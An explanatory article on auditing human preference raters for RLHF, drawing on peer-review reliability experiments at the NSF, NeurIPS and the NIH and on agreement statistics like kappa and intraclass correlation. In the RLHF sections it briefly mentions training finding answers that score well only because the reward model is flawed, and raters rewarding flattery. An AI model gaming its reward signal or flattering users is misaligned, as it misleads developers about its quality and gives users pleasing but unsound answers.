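# Auditing Human Preference Raters: Lessons from Studies of Peer-Review Reliability

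## Preference raters, peer reviewers and the meaning of reliability

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training AI models on people's judgements of their outputs. In the most common form, a person reads a prompt and two candidate answers and picks the better one, and developers use many thousands of these choices to shape how a chatbot answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two research groups that in 2011 independently proposed inferring a machine's objective from comparisons instead of numerical rewards. The approach is attractive because people find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write or define one.

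Flaws in the judgements affect the results of the method. Some preference raters, the people paid to make these judgements, are careless, some lack the knowledge a question needs, and some have tastes that few users share. A developer who wants to find the poor raters usually has no list of correct answers to check them against. Journals, conferences and funding agencies have the same problem with peer review, in which researchers judge one another's work, and a sizeable literature measures how serious it is. How much of that literature applies to raters depends on what kind of judgement a rater's choice is and how training uses it.

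### From a choice to a training signal

A preference pair consists of one prompt and two candidate answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on answers from many chatbots. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and the user should check a recent source. The rater chose the second answer, but the choice alone doesn't show whether the rater was rewarding the correct name or the caveat.

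Some projects ask raters how strongly they prefer the chosen answer. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes an early Anthropic project that used an eight-point scale with no middle option. The developers then reduced each rating to a binary preference for training. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer is only better than the one it was compared with, so both may be wrong.

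To turn choices into scores, developers generally use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons published in 1952. It gives each answer a hidden score r, the reward, and sets

P(rater prefers answer 1) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning. An answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by three points has a 95% chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

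A reward model learns these scores from raters' choices and can then score any new answer. Developers often build one by replacing a language model's final layer with one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means maximising the sum of log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all pairs. Each choice affects the gap between its two scores in proportion to 1 − σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), the probability that the model had assigned to the opposite choice. A choice that already had a probability of 95% therefore has little effect, while one with a probability of 5% has nineteen times as much. As a result, a single mistaken choice does more harm on an easy pair than on a close one.

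In the last step the chatbot generates answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. In Liu, Shi and Sun's formulation, training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the chatbot before this step. Without the penalty, training tends to find answers that score well only because the reward model is flawed. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the chatbot on the pairs themselves, so it depends just as much on the raters.

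Random choices and biased choices harm a reward model in different ways. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a rater who treats some pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest. Suppose that 90% of careful choices would go to answer 1, and that one choice in five is a coin flip. The observed share falls to 82% and the reward gap that fits it shrinks from 2.2 to 1.5, but the better answer still ranks first. Suppose instead that 55% of careful choices would go to the shorter answer, and that one choice in five goes to the longer answer whatever it contains. The shorter answer's share drops to 44%, and the reward model learns the wrong order. Collecting more choices of the same sort only makes it learn the wrong order more precisely. An error that several raters make in the same direction on the same items is a shared bias, which is much harder to audit for than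 carelessness.

### Who the raters are and how companies check them

The raters are mostly contractors. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of them working on ChatGPT for OpenAI. They read a real user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and critique several generated answers. Other OpenAI projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document obtained by Cox (2026, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*). Mercor, which recruits such workers, reports about 30,000 professionals on its platform each week (科技迷M, 2026, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*). *Humans in the machine* (Bianet, 2026) lists laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent holders of advanced degrees among the people who train AI.

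Many raters are well educated, but their working conditions can be poor. 科技迷M's report follows a former marketing writer, under the pseudonym Katya, whose first project ended without warning. She then accepted an offer to assess chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. The training session was at half past six on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed, and she worked until she had to sleep.

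Companies check this work in several ways. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, identifies the two main options as comparing raters' choices with the designers' "gold" answers and measuring how well raters agree with one another. Liu, Wang and colleagues say the industry relies mainly on inspection by experts. Companies can also mix in golden questions, which are pairs whose answer they already know, or check a rater's self-consistency by showing the same pair twice. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, propose basing raters' pay on how their choices compare with other raters' choices, since nobody can verify the choices directly.

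At OpenAI's suppliers, contractors review other contractors' work. Cox found that reviewers are told to look for signs of AI-written text and for work finished too fast. One contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. This single anonymous account doesn't show how common the practice is, but it does show what a check has to catch. Someone who clicks at random at an ordinary pace leaves neither of the signs reviewers look for.

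Developers can hardly judge a single rater by the final model's performance because, as Liu, Wang and colleagues observe, it is known only late, is noisy, and mixes the contributions of everyone who took part. Outsiders know little about which checks companies use. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

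### How far the parallel with peer review goes

Peer review and preference rating are hard to audit for the same reasons. Several fallible people judge the same kind of thing, there is no answer key, and evidence about who judged well comes late, if at all. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert shows two chatbots' short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. A conference reviewer who must decide whether a correct paper is interesting enough to accept is in much the same position. Peer review has the advantage of direct experiments, at the US National Science Foundation and at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that an independent rerun of the 2014 NeurIPS selection would have changed about half the accepted papers.

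Peer reviewers and preference raters differ considerably, and the differences do not all have the same implications for reliability. Reviewers are specialists in the field they judge, while raters are hired workers following a client's instructions. Experts can still be careless. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate AI-generated hypotheses drawn from the scientists' own papers, and excluded 22% of the participants after checks on comprehension and careless answering.

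A preference rater's reliability is easier to measure than a peer reviewer's because a rater can make thousands of quick choices, while a reviewer may spend hours on each of a handful of papers and write down reasons. If a rater agrees with colleagues about 70% of the time, a thousand choices are enough to estimate that rate to within about three percentage points either way, whereas six choices leave a margin of more than thirty-five. Agreement can be computed only when at least two people judge the same item. Conferences routinely send each submission to several reviewers, but a preference pair may have only one rater.

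Peer reviews and raters' choices are also used differently. A panel or an editor reads the reviews, can discount a hasty one, and decides. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes the standard procedure for raters' choices as fitting one reward model to all of them together. Raters don't have to defend an odd choice in a meeting, so nobody hears the reason for it, even if it is a good one.

Coyne separates three roles a rater can have: extending the designers' judgement to new cases, supplying evidence about some fact, and exercising authority as a representative of the public. A rater who disagrees with the others is probably mistaken if the job is to apply the designers' rules or report a fact, but if the job is to represent a population whose members disagree, the disagreement may be the information the developer needs. Peer review has a similar problem, since reviewers from different schools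 of thought can differ in good faith, but it is more acute for raters because they often aren't told which role they have.

The comparison is therefore an analogy to be tested against evidence on raters, and nobody seems to have drawn it explicitly in print yet. Bao and colleagues come nearest. They trained a reward model on scientists' preferences and used peer review as a human benchmark for its accuracy. From 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, they formed pairs of papers within each conference and counted how often two independent reviewers favoured the same paper. The reviewers agreed 61% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The biology reward model predicted the scientists' choices 69% of the time on novelty and 62% on feasibility. The benchmark is loose because the reviewers judged whole papers, while the scientists judged single hypotheses on one quality at a time.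 Bao and colleagues also use peer review only to evaluate a model, not to learn how to audit the people who supply the preferences.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far repeated or independent judgements of the same item agree. Validity is how far a judgement measures what it is meant to measure. Judgements can easily be reliable without being valid. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of a rater who reads "helpful" as "informative" when the developer also meant "kind" or "practical". That rater can give the same answers month after month and still measure the wrong quality. Ghafouri and colleagues also found a clear failure of reliability in PRISM, where one person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

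Low reliability limits validity, because judgements that vary at random cannot track anything closely, but high reliability does not guarantee validity. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), a study of reviewers who graded other reviewers' reports, notes that consistency would be high if most people lazily gave the middle score. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress from shared workloads could similarly push many raters' choices in the same direction, and that checks based on agreement would not remove this bias. They present this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, but have no results yet.

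### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. It is easy to read and easy to misread, since two people who never look at the answers will still agree fairly often. Kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement above what chance would give, as a share of the most that could be gained over chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

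Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs. Each picks the first answer 70 times, and they agree on 72 pairs.

| | Rater B picks first | Rater B picks second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A picks first | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Rater A picks second | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

If their choices were unrelated, both would pick the first answer on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs and the second on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. Chance agreement is therefore 58%, and κ = (0.72 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.33. If each rater had picked the first answer half the time, the same 72% agreement would have given a κ of 0.44.

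Kappa corrects for chance agreement using only the labels in the table, here "first" and "second". If two raters always choose the longer answer, and the developer has shuffled the order of the answers in each pair, each rater will pick the first answer about half the time. They will agree on every pair, so their kappa will be 1.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance). It allows any number of judges, missing ratings, and scales on which small disagreements should count less than large ones. That suits rating projects, where a different small group may rate each pair. For the table above, alpha is 0.34, almost the same as kappa.

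Peer-review studies more often deal with numerical scores and use the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between items and not from the judges:

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance from judges and error).

If the variance between papers is 1 and the variance between reviewers of the same paper is 2, the ICC is 1/3. Only some versions of the statistic count a reviewer's harshness on every paper against reliability. This choice matters when different papers go to different reviewers, but much less when every reviewer scores every paper.

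Averaging several judges helps, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives the amount. If one judge has reliability ρ, the average of k judges has reliability

ρ_k = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Averaging k independent errors divides their variance by k but doesn't change the differences between items. If a single judge has a reliability of ρ = 1/3, the average of three judges has a reliability of 0.60, and the average of eight has a reliability of 0.80. A panel can therefore be reliable even if its individual judges are not, provided that their errors are independent.

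A bias that all the judges share breaks that condition but leaves the reliability figures unchanged. Suppose that half of the variance between items in the example comes from real quality and half from a shared liking for length that is unrelated to quality. The ICC is still 1/3, and the average score of eight judges still has a reliability of 0.80. But quality now accounts for only 40% of the variance in that average, and adding more judges could not raise its share above 50%.

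### Two ways to audit a judge

Studies of peer review offer two methods for checking whether judges can be trusted, and both have counterparts for preference raters. One is to have the same work judged twice, by different people or by the same person, and look for judges who disagree with others or with their own earlier verdicts. This method needs no answer key, but it cannot detect errors that the judges share.

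The other is an outcome-based audit, which compares judges' past verdicts with an outcome measure, something observed later that stands in for true quality. For papers this might be citations, and for a chatbot's answers it might be whether the code ran or the user's problem went away. An outcome measure can expose a mistake that every judge made, but only if it does not share the bias behind that mistake. For instance, users may approve of the same flattery that raters reward. An audit based on user approval would then rate the raters who fall for flattery as the most reliable and flag the others as unreliable.

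## Experiments in which two panels judged the same submissions

In a duplicate review, two independent panels judge the same submissions and the organisers compare the results. Ordinary review records already show that two reviewers of one paper often disagree, but an editor or a funding official may resolve the disagreement before it affects the decision. Organisers therefore need a second panel to measure how often different reviewers would have led to a different decision.

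### The National Science Foundation experiment

Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon arranged for new reviewers to judge 150 grant proposals under the US National Science Foundation's (NSF) usual procedure for review by mail. They reported the experiment in *Science* in 1981. The NSF had supplied the proposals in 1977, soon after deciding on them. There were 50 each from chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics, and the NSF had funded half of those in each field. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences oversaw the work. In both the original review and the new one, about four reviewers rated each proposal from 10 (poor) to 50 (excellent).

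The average ratings from the two rounds correlated at 0.60 in chemical dynamics, 0.66 in economics and 0.62 in solid-state physics. Cole, Cole and Simon then ranked each field's 50 proposals by each set of ratings. They counted a decision as reversed if the proposal fell in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other. About a quarter of the decisions were reversed. Tossing a coin would reverse half, so a quarter is midway between perfect repeatability and pure chance. They concluded that a proposal's fate depends about half on the proposal and the applicant, and about half on the "luck of the reviewer draw".

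The experiment showed no systematic bias in the NSF's choice of reviewers. The new reviewers' ratings were about 7% lower on average, perhaps because the reviewers knew no money depended on their ratings (Harnad, 1985, *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*). Harnad, who edited a journal that published open commentary on its own articles, thought the data valuable but objected to almost everything Cole, Cole and Simon had inferred from them.

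### Harnad's critique

Harnad first objected to the sample. In 1975 the NSF had funded between 36% and 41% of new proposals in these fields, but half of the experimental sample had won funding. An official choosing among a whole season's proposals faces a different spread of quality, so Harnad saw no valid way to infer what that official would have decided. The problem would be worst if the 50 proposals in a field had clustered around the funding line, where a small change in rating could reverse a decision. Deliberate clustering is unlikely because the proposals were the latest 25 funded and the latest 25 declined in 1976, but that doesn't make the sample representative.

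The second round also produced only reviews, with no funding decisions. At the NSF, a program director makes those decisions after reading the ratings and the reviewers' written comments. Average ratings predicted the decisions imperfectly. In 1975 they accounted for 92% of the variance in funding decisions in chemical dynamics and 70% in solid-state physics by one statistical method, but only 54% and 47% by another. In economics the NSF also consulted a panel, which the experiment did not reproduce. The "reversals" are therefore changes of rank, and it is unknown how many grants would have gone to different people.

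Even as changes of rank, they add nothing to the correlations. If two sets of average ratings follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, then

P(a proposal changes halves) = arccos(r) / π.

Correlations of 0.60, 0.66 and 0.62 imply reversal rates of 30%, 27% and 29%, slightly more than the quarter that Cole, Cole and Simon counted. Anyone who knew the correlations could have predicted the reversal rate fairly well. Harnad thought the counts merely dramatised a result that sounds much less alarming when described as a "moderately high" correlation.

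The correlations themselves follow from how much individual reviewers differ. In solid-state physics the variance between proposals was 24.3, and the variance among NSF reviewers of the same proposal was 48.9. (The online copy of Harnad's article prints the first figure as 243, evidently with a decimal point missing, since 243 would imply a correlation of 0.95 between the two rounds.) The intraclass correlation for one reviewer is

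24.3 / (24.3 + 48.9) = 0.33.

Averaging four reviewers divides the second variance by four, which gives

24.3 / (24.3 + 12.2) = 0.67.

The reliability of a panel's average is also the expected correlation between the averages of two such panels. The reliability here is 0.67, close to the observed correlation of 0.62. The small shortfall is unsurprising because some proposals had only one or two reviewers. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) lists single-reviewer reliabilities of 0.18 to 0.37 for the experiment as a whole, so solid-state physics was towards the upper end.

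Harnad's remedy was to use more reviewers. The same two variances show how much that would help:

| Reviewers per panel | Expected correlation between panels | Proposals changing halves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 39% |
| 4 | 0.67 | 27% |
| 8 | 0.80 | 21% |
| 16 | 0.89 | 15% |

Four times as many reviewers would not quite halve the number of reversals, and few funders could find sixteen qualified people for every proposal.

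Finally, Harnad objected to the word "random", because reviewers who disagree may each have good reasons. He regarded some disagreement as essential to science. Program directors evidently found it useful, because they tended to ask for more reviews when the first four conflicted. Harnad suggested that hearing conflicting, well-argued opinions might even make a director's decision more valid, though he accepted that only evidence could settle this.

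Stephen Cole later made a similar argument in a comment printed with Cicchetti's *The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions* (1993), attributing low reliability to a lack of consensus at the research frontier rather than to biased reviewers or a defective system. Cicchetti had suggested adding reviewers. Cole replied that a larger sample would come closer to the average opinion of everyone eligible to review, but that following this average might keep out work that goes against current thinking.

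Harnad is right that the reversal count is the correlation in another form, and that we can infer little from it about actual funding decisions. The argument about rational disagreement is less damaging to Cole, Cole and Simon than it looks, because even if every reviewer has excellent reasons, it is still luck for an applicant when a proposal reaches sympathetic reviewers and does better as a result.

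### NeurIPS 2014

In 2014, NeurIPS ran an experiment that avoided two of the problems Harnad had identified. Its program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, drew about 10% of the 1,678 submissions at random, so the sample covered the full range of quality. They also had two committees make real decisions on these papers. They divided the reviewers between the committees at random, but divided the area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, by hand so that both committees had the necessary expertise. Authors answered each set of reviews separately, and the conference accepted a paper if either committee wanted it.

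Of the 170 papers selected, 166 completed the process:

| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9%. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would have disagreed on 37.5%. Kappa for the table is 0.33.

The two committees split on about a quarter of the submissions, which surprised few people. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* reports that the chairs had predicted 25% and 20%, and that the median guess in a public forecasting contest was about 30%. The result that drew attention was that each committee rejected about half of the 43 or 44 papers the other accepted. Both figures come from the same disagreements, but the overall split rate divides them by all submissions, most of which both committees rejected. Those shared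 rejections lower the overall rate without showing whether an accepted paper deserved acceptance.

The well-known "half" is also an imprecise estimate, because it rests on only about 40 acceptances per committee. A Bayesian analysis in the same paper puts the share of accepted papers that a second committee would also accept at between 38% and 64%. Random selection would give about 25%, so the committees did better than chance. The area chairs, unlike the reviewers, knew which papers were in the experiment and may have treated them slightly more leniently.

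### Shared quality, harshness and individual opinion

NeurIPS reviewers scored papers from 1 to 10, and the average scores from the two committees had a correlation of 0.55. To work out where the disagreement came from, the chairs used a model that they had built to correct for harsh and generous reviewers. It splits the score that reviewer j gives to paper i into three parts:

y_ij = f_i + b_j + ε_ij.

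The first term, f_i, is the part of a paper's score that is the same for every reviewer. The chairs called it "objective quality", but it also includes any bias the reviewers share. If they were all too impressed by long proofs, a paper with long proofs would have a higher f_i.

The second term, b_j, is the reviewer's offset, which is the same for every paper that person reviews. A reviewer with an offset of +0.5 scores every paper half a point higher than the others would. Such an offset becomes visible when one reviewer repeatedly gives papers higher scores than the other people who read them.

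The remaining term, ε_ij, is the reviewer's particular opinion of this paper. It may come from special expertise, a misunderstanding, a dislike of the topic or a bad mood, and the model can't separate these causes. For example, a score of 7 might consist of 6 points for shared quality, half a point for the reviewer's general generosity and half a point for their enthusiasm for this paper.

The model treats each term as a draw from a normal distribution, which lets it estimate three variances from about 6,000 scores without having to pin down every paper and reviewer separately:

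| Part of the score | Variance |
|---|---|
| Shared quality, f | 1.28 |
| Reviewer's offset, b | 0.24 |
| Individual opinion, ε | 1.27 |

Differences in reviewers' harshness account for only about 9% of the total variation in scores, so correcting for them is worthwhile but cannot remove much of the disagreement. After the correction, shared quality and individual opinion contribute almost equally to the variation, which is why the chairs said that half of it was subjective.

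The committees' average scores agreed less than the model implies. Each average covered at least three reviewers, and with three the model predicts a correlation of 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3) = 0.75, about three standard errors above the observed 0.55. The chairs thought the model explained the observed value because they compared it with 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27) = 0.50, which is the predicted correlation between two single reviewers. Their simulation of the whole conference also overestimated agreement. It predicted that a second committee would accept about 63% of the first committee's papers, against the observed 50%, although the small sample could explain that gap.

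The chairs did not regard more consistency as an improvement in itself. They argued that if some errors are unavoidable, it may be better for those errors to vary between committees, so that no one type of paper is rejected every time. This argument is reasonable for a field with many conferences, where a rejected author can try again. It applies less well to reward-model training, which combines all the judgements into one result.

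### NeurIPS 2021

By 2021 NeurIPS had more than five times as many submissions, and many researchers believed that its reviewing had become more arbitrary. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) ran a larger version of the experiment as the 2021 program chairs and describe it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. They again copied a random 10% of the submissions, but split the reviewers separately for each paper and did not tell either committee that a copy existed.

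The two committees disagreed on 203 of the 882 duplicated papers, or 23.0%. Random decisions at the same acceptance rates would have led to disagreement on 35.1%. On average, each committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other had accepted, almost the same share as in 2014. Kappa was 0.34, also close to its 2014 value.

The 882 include 118 papers whose authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews, and the main analysis counts these as agreed rejections. Without them, the split rate rises to 26.6% and the chance rate to 38.7%. These rates are even closer to the 2014 result, which left out papers that did not complete the process. Neither analysis shows any sign that growth had made reviewing noisier.

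Beygelzimer and colleagues could also examine what would have happened if the conference had been more or less selective, because area chairs flagged decisions that could easily have gone one step up or down.

| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Accepted papers that the other committee would reject | Improvement over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those chosen for talks or "spotlights" | 3.1% | 88.8% | 8% |
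| Actual list without its weakest papers | 16.0% | 63.2% | 25% |
| Actual list | 22.7% | 50.6% | 35% |
| Actual list plus the strongest rejections | 34.4% | 42.7% | 35% |

One committee picked 29 papers for talks or spotlights and the other picked 25, with only three in common. This is partly because scores are noisy. The papers with the highest scores tend to be good papers that were also lucky in their reviewers, and that luck doesn't carry over to a second committee. The top row somewhat overstates the effect, because chairs chose talks partly for their appeal to a broad audience, which is a matter of taste. But the trend is also visible between the second and third rows, where audience appeal wasn't a factor.

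On 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though the members of each committee were unanimous. An organiser who saw only one committee would have thought these papers were easy to judge.

Authors' behaviour may have inflated the disagreement. The chairs had asked authors to answer both sets of reviews independently, but some focused on the copy with the better scores, and in 50 pairs they commented only on that copy. The effect on the main figures is probably small, since the conference accepted only two of those 50 papers.

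The score correlations allow a rough comparison with the NSF. In 2021 the average final scores from the two committees had a correlation of 0.59. Assuming three reviewers per committee, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a single reviewer's reliability as 0.29 in 2014 and 0.32 in 2021. The NSF figure for solid-state physics in the 1970s was 0.33. A single expert's score seems to be about equally reliable in all three cases, despite the differences in subject, scale and century.

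### Mock panels at the National Institutes of Health

At NeurIPS and in many grant competitions, reviewers discuss a submission before the final decision. In *'Your comments are meaner than your score'*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) tested how discussion affects agreement. They recruited 42 experienced reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's largest funder of biomedical research, and formed four panels that followed the agency's procedures. The panels drew on the same pool of 25 real cancer-research applications. Within a panel, three reviewers first scored each application independently, from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The panel then discussed the better-scoring half of its applications, and every member gave each of these a final score.

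Pier and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

| Scores | Agreement within panels | Agreement between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Three reviewers, before discussion | 0.090 | 0.231 |
| Three reviewers, after discussion | 0.553 | 0.095 |
| Whole panel, after discussion | 0.665 | −0.052 |

Before discussion, agreement was higher between panels than among members of the same panel only because the second column compares average scores. Averaging three scores with a reliability of 0.090 should produce a reliability of 0.229, almost exactly what Pier and colleagues found. After discussion, members of the same panel agreed more with one another, but the panels agreed less. For one application, the reviewers' average scores in the three panels that discussed it were 2.0, 2.7 and 3.3 before discussion, and the same reviewers' averages were 2.0, 2.7 and 5.0 afterwards.

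Recordings of the meetings show how this can happen. In one panel, three reviewers had each announced a final score of 4 when the chair said this was generous, given the serious concerns they had raised. One reviewer changed to 5, and the other two immediately followed. The panel's final score was 50 (the NIH multiplies the score by ten), while another panel gave the same application 30. Each panel had developed its own understanding of what the scores meant.

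Agreement within panels increased partly because of a rule that members who had not reviewed an application should stay within the range set by those who had. It is less certain that discussion moved the panels further apart. The average gap between the highest and lowest panel scores rose from 0.71 to 1.31 points, but this comparison covers only 12 applications and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Pier and colleagues cite a Finnish experiment with two panels and 65 applications in which discussion did not improve reliability, so the safer conclusion is that discussion doesn't help panels agree with one another. High agreement among judges who have conferred is therefore poor evidence that another group would reach the same verdict, and the same would apply to preference raters who discuss difficult cases before a company measures their agreement.

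In a second NIH study, *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) analysed 43 reviewers' scores and written critiques of 25 applications. They found no agreement among the reviewers, the most pessimistic result in this literature. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, reports that the team was surprised that each reviewer was consistent in how they turned the number of weaknesses into a score, but that different reviewers did it differently.

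Erosheva and colleagues showed that the result doesn't prove grant review is completely arbitrary, although some later writers took it as proof. All 25 applications eventually won funding, so they were all fairly good. The intraclass correlation depends on the variance between items, and choosing only good applications removes most of it. If the variance between the NSF's physics proposals had been 5 instead of 24.3, with reviewers just as inconsistent, a single reviewer's reliability would have dropped from 0.33 to 0.09. The 2018 estimate was also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.14. With so few scores per application, the usual methods can return exactly zero when the true value is higher.

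Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability*, demonstrated the effect on 72 biomedical applications, each with three reviewers. Over the full range of applications, a single reviewer's score had a reliability of 0.37. When they kept only the best-scoring fifth or less, the estimates were low and several were zero, although the reviewers and their scores were the same. Comparisons of reliability figures should therefore account for how varied the items were. The low reliability among the best applications is still a problem for a funder that can support only one in ten and has to choose among the good ones. Similarly, even careful raters are likely to show low agreement if they are given only pairs of similarly good answers.

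### Which reviewer was right

Duplicate review gives a lower bound on the error rate. If each paper has one correct decision, exactly one committee is wrong whenever the two disagree, so their average error rate must be at least half their disagreement rate, or about 13% at NeurIPS in 2014. Duplicate review doesn't give a corresponding upper bound, because both committees may be wrong about a paper on which they agree. The 2014 chairs later compared scores with citations, which are evidence from outside the experiment.

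The split rate also doesn't show which committee made a mistake, or whether either did. After the 2021 conference, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the chairs responsible for split papers the other committee's reviews and asked what had happened. In 48% of responses, the chairs said that the paper was borderline and could have gone either way. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. Some splits arose because one committee noticed an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. In those cases, an auditor can tell which committee was right, but only by reading the reviews and checking the claim. The chairs who responded were self-selected, and their answers covered 99 of the 203 split papers. Chairs from both committees responded for only 18 papers.

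Having other people judge the reviewers doesn't avoid the problem of disagreement. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* reports that people who graded the same review disagreed about its quality 28% to 32% of the time, about as often as reviewers disagree about papers.

Identifying an unreliable individual is harder still. In 2014 most NeurIPS reviewers had four papers and none had more than five. Even if the organisers knew the shared quality of every paper exactly, four scores would account for only 43% of the variance in reviewers' harshness, given the variances from the calibration model. Erratic judgement is even more difficult to detect. If all reviewers were equally erratic, the variance estimated from one reviewer's four scores could easily be anywhere from a fourteenth of the true value to three times it. The calibration model assumes that individual opinion varies by the same amount for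 every reviewer, so it cannot identify anyone as careless.

Reviewers' backgrounds seem to explain little of their disagreement. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 ordinary reviews from four Norwegian research funders to see whether disagreement was linked to factors such as reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another. They found several statistically significant associations, but most were small. A funder that replaced its reviewers based on these traits could expect little improvement in agreement.

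## How far preference raters agree with one another and with themselves

Studies often find that two people comparing the same pair of chatbot answers pick the same one about 70% of the time. OpenAI found roughly that rate in its early work on RLHF, and some recent studies find it among specialists who spend an hour or more on a comparison. Other datasets show much more or much less agreement, partly because the tasks differ and developers calculate agreement differently.

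### Agreement between raters

In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had raters choose between summaries of online posts. The raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Two years later, about 40 contractors compared answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI had picked them partly because their rankings matched the researchers' own, and they agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second, unscreened group from the same suppliers agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, so the screening did not produce unusually high agreement.

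Two larger datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, originally included only combined verdicts. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) released and analysed the individual ratings. In MultiPref, four raters judged each of about 10,000 pairs and could call one answer slightly or significantly better, or call the two tied. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored both answers in each of about 12,000 pairs for helpfulness, and Zhang and colleagues took the difference between a rater's two scores as that rater's preference. They measured agreement with quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement in proportion to the square of its size, and found values of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

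Raters' preferences diverged on about 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better, unless all of them chose a tie or only a slight preference. On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters said one answer was significantly better while others said the same of the other answer.

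The ratings in the published version of HelpSteer2 agree more closely because its developers removed much of the disagreement. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports an initial weighted kappa of 0.465 for helpfulness scores. The developers kept only the three most similar of up to five ratings per item, and their supplier removed raters it distrusted or who often disagreed with others. Kappa rose to 0.706.

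Part of that increase is automatic. If five people flip coins to choose between two answers, at least three must choose the same one, so keeping the three most similar choices would produce a kappa of 1. HelpSteer2's five-point scale weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.890 for a successor with 40,476 pairs, many rated by specialists in science, code or a particular language. A figure that high is hard to interpret without knowing how many ratings the developers discarded first.

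Experts do not always agree on which work is better. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work, experts compared deliverables from their own occupation without knowing who or what had produced them. Their first assessment of a task took 109 minutes on average, yet they agreed only 71% of the time. When other experts re-examined tasks that GPT-5 had lost to a human professional, 23% of their ratings reversed the verdict.

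*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) found almost the same rate, 71.4%, when three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Kappa was 0.43 overall, but ranged from 0.50 on law and regulation to 0.35 on the arts.

The highest agreement rate without obvious filtering comes from *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a platform on which researchers compare AI answers to questions about the scientific literature. A second expert judged 400 pairs and agreed with the first on 82% of them. All the raters had published at least two papers and received an hour's training, and the second expert's background closely matched the first's. At the low end, three raters who compared answers in emotional conversations for *AttuneBench* (2026) agreed 57.6% of the time on average. Two of them agreed on only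 49.1% of pairs, slightly less than chance.

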